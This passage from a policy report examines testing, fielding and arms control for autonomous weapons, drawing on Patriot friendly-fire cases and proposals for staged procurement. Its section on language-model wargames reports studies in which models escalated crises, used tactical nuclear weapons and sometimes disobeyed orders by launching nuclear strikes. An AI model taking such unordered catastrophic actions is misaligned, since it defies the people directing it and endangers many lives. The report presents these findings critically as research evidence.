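4. The crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

Later that week, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Its pilot thought he was under attack and fired a missile that damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt.

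On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When a radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

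The Army already knew about some of these faults. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the system, and it also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

This record looks better or worse depending on what we count. Allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But it fired at only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of its 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a failure to show a rate below one in 20,000. They could have found the causes with much less testing, because the identification faults kept appearing in ordinary exercises.

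The haste in the Patriot case was in sending a battery to war without its communications equipment and with known faults. The system itself had been in service since the 1980s, so this is not a case of a startup rushing a new product. The Patriot also seems to have stopped all nine missiles, which could have killed many soldiers. People also shoot down friendly aircraft without automation. In 1994 two American fighter pilots saw two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot both down, killing 26 people.

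### One fault in every weapon

A software fault is present in every weapon running the same version, whereas a tired soldier's mistake usually affects only one. If each of an army's 1,000 drones has a separate 2% chance of failing, the army will lose about 20 and almost never more than 40. If there is instead a 2% chance that one hidden fault disables them all, the average loss is still 20, but the army could lose all 1,000 on the same day.

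A similar fault had deadly results in an earlier Patriot failure. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and converting the count into seconds introduced a tiny rounding error. After 100 hours of continuous running, the clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

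Every Patriot with that software had the same fault. It had not mattered much before, because the Army expected to move the batteries often and run them for only a few hours at a time. A test lasting several days would have revealed it.

The Dhahran case is also an argument for updating software faster. Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks before the attack, and the Army had already corrected the software, but the new version did not reach Dhahran until the day after. A software correction can be copied to a whole fleet, while a faulty metal part has to be replaced in each weapon.

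But a fast update system can spread a new fault. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it within 80 minutes. In a war, jamming might stop an army from withdrawing a bad update from its drones, and an enemy who discovered the fault could attack immediately.

### How could two automated systems escalate a crisis?

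Suppose two rival navies send uncrewed boats into the same strait:

1. One boat's software mistakes the other's navigation radar for a targeting radar and jams it.
2. The other boat's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and launches a drone at the jammer.
3. The first boat detects the launch and fires at the crewed ship that controls its opponent.

If each response takes three seconds, the exchange is over in about ten seconds, before an officer on either side can find out what is happening. Each rule may have seemed sensible in tests, because the navies kept their software secret from each other and each had to test its boat against a guess about the other's.

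Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push US share prices down by about 9% within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss soon afterwards, and a five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Rival navies have no shared exchange to pause their weapons, and they can't undo a sinking the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that the great powers managed Cold War crises partly because their leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other. But people sometimes had far less time. In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system, which the government had rushed into service, reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided within minutes that it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. If the response had been automatic,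 he would have had no chance to doubt the report.

Uncrewed weapons may also make a crisis easier to contain. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger is probably that a fast exchange of fire between small weapons kills sailors, and leaders then feel they have to respond.

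### Wargames with language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied how language models behave in simulated crises by having them run eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five models escalated. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare, but some escalations were sudden and hard to predict.

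The problem persists in newer models despite their better reasoning. In 2025 Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Fujimoto and Benz report that the models took catastrophic actions without instruction and sometimes disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes.

In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model conceded.

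These results are weak evidence about what a real command would do:

- A model may treat the game as fiction, where nobody dies and stories often end in war.
- Researchers put nuclear strikes on the menu, while most real officers can't order one.
- A president has advisers, allies and time to change his mind.
- Small changes to the instructions can change a model's choices.
- Few of the studies compare the models with people. One that did, with 214 national security experts, found that they often made similar choices but that the models could be more aggressive.

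The experiments are evidence against relying on a language model's advice in a crisis. A model that suggests escalation in one run in a hundred could still influence a tired staff officer who sees only that run. The experiments show little about the startups' drones, most of which use much narrower software to fly and recognise objects.

### The harm that delay can do

Soldiers can also die because a weapon arrives late. In February 2005, US Marines in Iraq urgently requested more than 1,000 armoured vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast of roadside bombs. Their headquarters did not act on the request for well over a year, and the Pentagon made the vehicles a top priority only in 2007. An internal Marine study concluded that the delay had led to hundreds of deaths and injuries. Two economists later found that the vehicles had saved no more lives than cheaper ones with medium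 armour, a finding the Pentagon disputed. Even if the economists were right, troops in lightly armoured vehicles needed better protection sooner.

Defences against drones are a similar case today. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan that reportedly had jammers but no weapon that could shoot drones down. If drones killed ten soldiers a month in one area and a new gun would prevent half of those deaths, six months of testing would mean 30 preventable deaths. If the untested gun had a 20% chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter carrying 12 people, the expected loss would be 2.4 lives. On those numbers the army should field the gun immediately, as long as civilian aircraft stay away.

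Delay could do far more harm if it weakened deterrence. If a year's delay made a war that would kill 100,000 people one percentage point more likely, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. Rushed weapons that frightened a rival could raise the risk by the same amount, and no available evidence can distinguish effects this small from zero.

Delay can also leave armies with less accurate weapons. An unguided bomb can miss by tens of metres, so pilots may drop several to destroy one building. A better guidance system could save people in nearby buildings. But accuracy helps only if the target is correct, and the Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab was a very accurate weapon.

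### Which harms would testing prevent?

| Harm | What better testing could reduce | What a perfectly tested system would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets | Misidentified objects, and screens that encourage quick approval | Outdated target lists, ignored warnings and permissive rules |
| Attacks on one's own side | Bad classification and poor identification in exercises | Transponders that fail in flight, and mistaken orders |
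| Fleet-wide faults | Clock errors and faulty updates | A trick that an enemy invents later |
| Escalation | False alarms and overreactions to them | Clashes with a rival's secret software, and deliberate attacks |

Testing would help most with the Patriot's faults, which engineers could have reproduced on a range. It would help least with a rule that allows 20 civilian deaths for one fighter, because software that worked perfectly under that rule could find more fighters and so lead to more civilian deaths.

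## What would allow speed without giving up proof that systems work?

Several proposals would help armies find faults like the Patriot's earlier, or make them harder to ignore, without delaying weapons much. A country can adopt most of these proposals by itself, but agreements between rivals are harder to reach and much harder to check.

| Proposal | Effect on time | Likely opponents | Tried before? |
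|---|---|---|---|
| More test ranges and staff | Shortens queues | Officials who want to save money | Partly, in the Drone Dominance trials |
| Independent testers from the prototype stage | Saves redesign later | Firms that want to keep early failures private | Yes, on the US Army's command network |
| Test data and failure logs for the buyer | Adds some negotiation | Firms that fear for their trade secrets | Partly, in Germany |
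| Fielding in stages | First units wait less, last units wait longer | Firms and investors that want large early orders | Yes, in US and German contracts |
| Retesting scaled to the software change | Saves weeks on most updates | Few, but they disagree about who decides | Yes, for medical software |

### More ranges and testers

More test ranges could shorten firms' waits without requiring them to skip tests. Suppose eight firms each need 300 flights, and the only range can manage ten a day. Each firm uses the range for 30 working days, so the last one waits 210 working days, or about ten months, before its first flight. With four ranges, it would wait only 30 working days. The actual benefit depends on how long firms queue now, which the Pentagon could measure and publish.

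Steckler wants the Pentagon to expand its simulators and its large desert ranges, and to set up ranges where units can routinely fly and crash drones. He also wants full-time staff who try to fool a weapon's sensors and corrupt its training data, as an enemy would. He cites a RAND estimate that testing makes up 15% of development costs for guided weapons and 21% for aircraft. At that rate, a third more testing would add about $5 million to a missile that costs $100 million to develop.

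Toh and Ayoub want a larger DOT&E that tests more AI programmes, including semi-autonomous weapons. They also want it to stay independent and keep publishing a yearly unclassified report. The office oversees 268 systems and has 46 staff left, so each would have nearly six systems to follow even if they all did nothing else. Steckler puts the staff cut at nearly 74% rather than about half, possibly because he counts contractors.

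### Early testers and shared records

An independent tester who joins at the prototype stage can find a fault before production begins. In Air Force tests in 2021, a target recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25% of the time. According to Toh and Ayoub, the footage it received was shot from a different perspective than its training footage. Someone who had seen both sets of footage early on might have predicted the problem.

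The THAAD missile defence system shows how much time a rushed start can waste. The Pentagon signed the contract in 1992 and testing began in 1995, but years of failed tests followed and the first system entered service only in 2008. Steckler reports that its maker, Lockheed, blamed the failures on rushed development and poor quality control.

Testers who join early may become attached to a design they helped to improve. An army can reduce this risk by having one team advise the company and another write the final assessment.

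The testers also need the company's records. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to use its existing contracting powers to negotiate access to the data it needs for audits, and Steckler wants it to require technical data packages. A useful contract would give testers a log of every flight, including failed ones, with the software version, weather, any jamming and the result.

Companies reasonably worry that a competitor could get their designs, so the contract could let the government use their data for testing and safety but forbid it to share the data with rival manufacturers. The government should ask for this access before it signs, because it loses much of its bargaining power once troops depend on the product.

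For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that these firms prefer flexible, negotiated contracts that the government awards promptly. An army could therefore promise a decision within weeks to any firm that agrees to share its logs.

### How would staged fielding work?

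Suppose an army wants 5,000 of the loitering munitions from the earlier example, which can either strike autonomously or require an operator to approve each strike. The army orders 200 now, with an option to buy the other 4,800. It has five test ranges that can each run ten flights a day. A flight is clean if the munition stays inside its permitted area and attacks nothing it shouldn't.

| Stage | Evidence | What the army would know | What it could field |
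|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3: prototype | 100 clean flights with an operator | Dangerous failure rate below about 3% | Nothing |
| Months 4–6: trials with ordinary troops | 300 clean flights in total | Rate below about 1% in the conditions tested | 200 munitions for one brigade, with an operator approving each strike |
| Months 7–12: limited use | 1,000 clean flights in total, including in winter | Rate below about 0.3%, and whether operators become careless | All 5,000, with an operator approving each strike |
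| Months 13–18: autonomous mode | 3,000 clean autonomous flights with unchanged recognition software | Rate below about 0.1% in the conditions tested | Autonomous mode, at first only in areas without civilians |

The brigade would get its first munitions after six months, a year earlier than if the army waited for proof that the autonomous mode worked. The failure rates assume that flights are independent. Even the 3,000 autonomous flights would take only 60 working days across the five ranges. The rest of the 18 months would be used for repairs, training, waiting for winter, and specialists' attempts to defeat the software.

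Staging also limits the damage from a fault that the trials missed. If damp storage makes 5% of the munitions fail, about 10 of the first 200 will fail, compared with about 250 if the army had bought all 5,000 at once.

If one of the first 300 flights goes wrong, the army needs about 174 more to show a failure rate below 1%, which would take four days on five ranges. If the company has to retrain the recognition software, the army should start the 300 flights again, which would take six days on five ranges or six weeks on one. Because more ranges shorten these delays, they make it easier for everyone to admit a failure.

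In an emergency, the army could give the munition to a unit under attack after the first 100 flights, keeping an operator in charge and accepting a possible 3% failure rate. Such exceptions need an end date. Toh and Ayoub would limit waivers of AI safeguards to one year, with a plan to meet the missed requirements. They would also let weapons skip senior review for "urgent military need" only in real emergencies, such as when delay would put troops in imminent danger.

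The main weakness of staged fielding is that officials may approve the next stage whatever the results, because the factory has already hired workers and the brigade has finished training. The army should write down the pass marks before the first flight and publish any decision to ignore them. It could also pay the company a fixed fee to keep its production line ready between stages, so a delay doesn't bankrupt the company.

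The Pentagon's plan for Castelion's Blackbeard missile already works partly like this, because the order depends on testing. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon is seeking permission to buy more than 12,000 of the missiles over five years. Several smaller steps would be safer than the plan's single large one.

### Who decides how much to retest?

Companies and testers could agree in advance how much testing each kind of update needs. They can agree that a new menu needs less than a new recognition model and still disagree about a change to the navigation software, and a company has a reason to call every update minor. The agreement could require, for example, that after any change to the radio or navigation, the company rerun the old tests and repeat the flights under jamming.

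US medical regulators already use a similar system. Since 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device, including its software. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Unlike medical software, however, military software faces an enemy trying to fool it, so an army would have to reopen the plan whenever the enemy found a new way to do so.

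Toh and Ayoub report that some industry leaders have gone further, urging the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software sufficiently. This would be fast, and the company knows its own code best. Toh and Ayoub compare the proposal to American regulators' decision to give Boeing authority over its own inspections, which experts believe contributed to design flaws behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

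Self-certification seems reasonable for minor updates if independent testers recheck a random sample. Suppose a company labels five major updates as minor in a year. Testers who recheck one in ten of its self-certified updates have a 41% chance of catching at least one of the five, and rechecking one in four raises the chance to 76%. The threat of losing the right to self-certify would then be a strong deterrent, because the company would have to wait for outside approval of every small update.

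### Where do critics and firms agree?

Critics and firms agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Toh and Ayoub report that after its failures in military tests, Anduril acknowledged the value of testing that can "catch issues in controlled settings rather than in the field". Its chief executive's request for head-to-head trials fits Steckler's advice to discard failures quickly. Defence technology executives have complained about short-term budgets, and a predictable budget would also make it easier to buy in stages.

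They disagree mainly about who keeps the records and who decides that a product has passed. The two research groups also disagree on some points. Steckler thinks field tests by soldiers may be enough for cheap drones with narrow abilities. Toh and Ayoub want DOT&E to cover more of the AI programmes and Congress to consider extending senior review to some semi-autonomous weapons.

Steckler's approach fits a small reconnaissance drone better, since a long review could cost more than the drone. But price is a poor guide to how much testing an armed drone needs, because a $1,000 drone can kill as many bystanders as an expensive one. An army should base its testing requirements on how much harm a failure could do and how many units will use the weapon.

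Steckler also proposes an anonymous channel for soldiers to report failing equipment. It would cost little, and could reveal faults that neither the company nor a commander wants to write down. But testers would still need the flight logs to tell whether a failure came from the drone or from poor crew training.

### What have countries agreed on military AI?

Domestic reforms don't stop a rival from cutting its own tests. Governments have tried four ways to deal with that, and none of them legally limits an autonomous weapon:

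| Measure | Participants | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 countries, including the US but not China or Russia | Nothing legally. They promise to test military AI rigorously |
| Summits on responsible military AI, since 2023 | Different countries endorse each text | Nothing legally |
| UN weapons talks, extended in November 2026 | The 128 parties to a 1980 convention | Work on a possible agreement for two more years |
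| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | The US and China | Talk to each other, and set up a channel for AI incidents |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Countries that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its life, to check that systems which keep learning don't lose critical safety features, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These promises closely match good testing practice. But the declaration doesn't set a minimum number of trials or a maximum failure rate, and nobody inspects the results, so a country that endorses it could still field a drone after 20 test flights.

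Support for the summits has weakened. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the text from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China declined to. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

The UN talks could lead to binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Before the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

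Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked it. The accounts are compatible because the convention works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a proposal.

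The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts will spend two years developing an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that countries had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than discussion, but countries have no new duties before the experts finish.

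Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, which wouldn't need Russia's consent but wouldn't bind Russia either. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took the outside route in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and several countries bordering Russia have recently left it because they fear an invasion.

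The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need agreed tests, because otherwise a government could call its own weapon predictable after one successful trial. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, and many countries must also review whether each new weapon is legal. Without test results, the lawyers doing those reviews can't tell whether a munition distinguishes a tank from a bus.

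The United States announced its dialogue with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between the two presidents. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The announcement didn't commit either country to limiting or testing any weapon, but the incident channel could be useful if an uncrewed boat malfunctioned near a rival's ship.

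### Could anyone check a limit on autonomy?

Arms control usually depends on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons.

No similar detector exists for autonomy. Two drones can have the same wings, camera and computer, while one waits for a pilot's approval and the other chooses its own target. Inspectors could read the software, but they would also learn from it how to defeat the drone. Even if they found nothing forbidden, the owner could install a different version after they left.

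Research into how AI models work internally might eventually help, but Fujimoto and Benz think it is too immature to provide evidence that all experts would accept. It also wouldn't solve the problem of a later update.

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that a country keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and approved. It would give inspectors only a hash, a short code calculated from the record. If the inspectors later questioned an attack, the country would show them the record, and they could recalculate the code to check that nobody had altered the record. The country would keep most of its records secret, but inspectors would have evidence about the cases they chose.

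This would work best for a drone that sends its records home before it strikes. A country could still leave an attack out of the system, or blame jamming for a missing record. A record could also show approval by an operator who pressed "approve" without looking.

States sometimes keep promises that nobody verifies. The convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, yet armies seem largely to have obeyed it. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built a huge programme. The temptation to cheat would probably be stronger with limits on autonomy than with the laser ban, because autonomy could keep drones working under jamming, while blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons couldn't do.

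Limits on behaviour that others can see are more realistic. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed rules to stop their warships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other, and neither had to inspect the other's ships. Rival navies could similarly agree to keep uncrewed boats at least 500 metres from crewed warships. A captain could measure the distance without knowing anything about the boat's software.

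### Could rivals share test standards and accident notices?

Countries could share some test methods without revealing how well their weapons perform. An army could announce that it tests every autonomous weapon in at least four climates, under jamming and with ordinary troops. It should keep the jamming frequencies and the results secret, because they would help an enemy find a weakness. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about a rival's capability can increase the danger, so it makes sense to share evidence of caution instead.

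A rival may not believe a government that announces strict standards, because the government could secretly ignore them. Allies can get better assurance by watching one another's trials and using the same format for failure logs. Rivals could begin with a less sensitive subject, such as how an uncrewed boat should behave when it loses contact with its operator.

Accident notices could reveal even less. Suppose an uncrewed boat crosses into another country's waters. Its owner could send this message: "Our boat has left its area because of a fault. This is not an attack. We have ordered it to stop." The owner would be admitting a fault without revealing that the navigation software couldn't cope with a lost satellite signal. It could share that detail months later, after fixing the fault, or keep it secret.

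One precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. But an accident notice could also be a trick to cover a real attack, so the other side would want to see the boat stop before relaxing.

Calls between rival governments also require the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.
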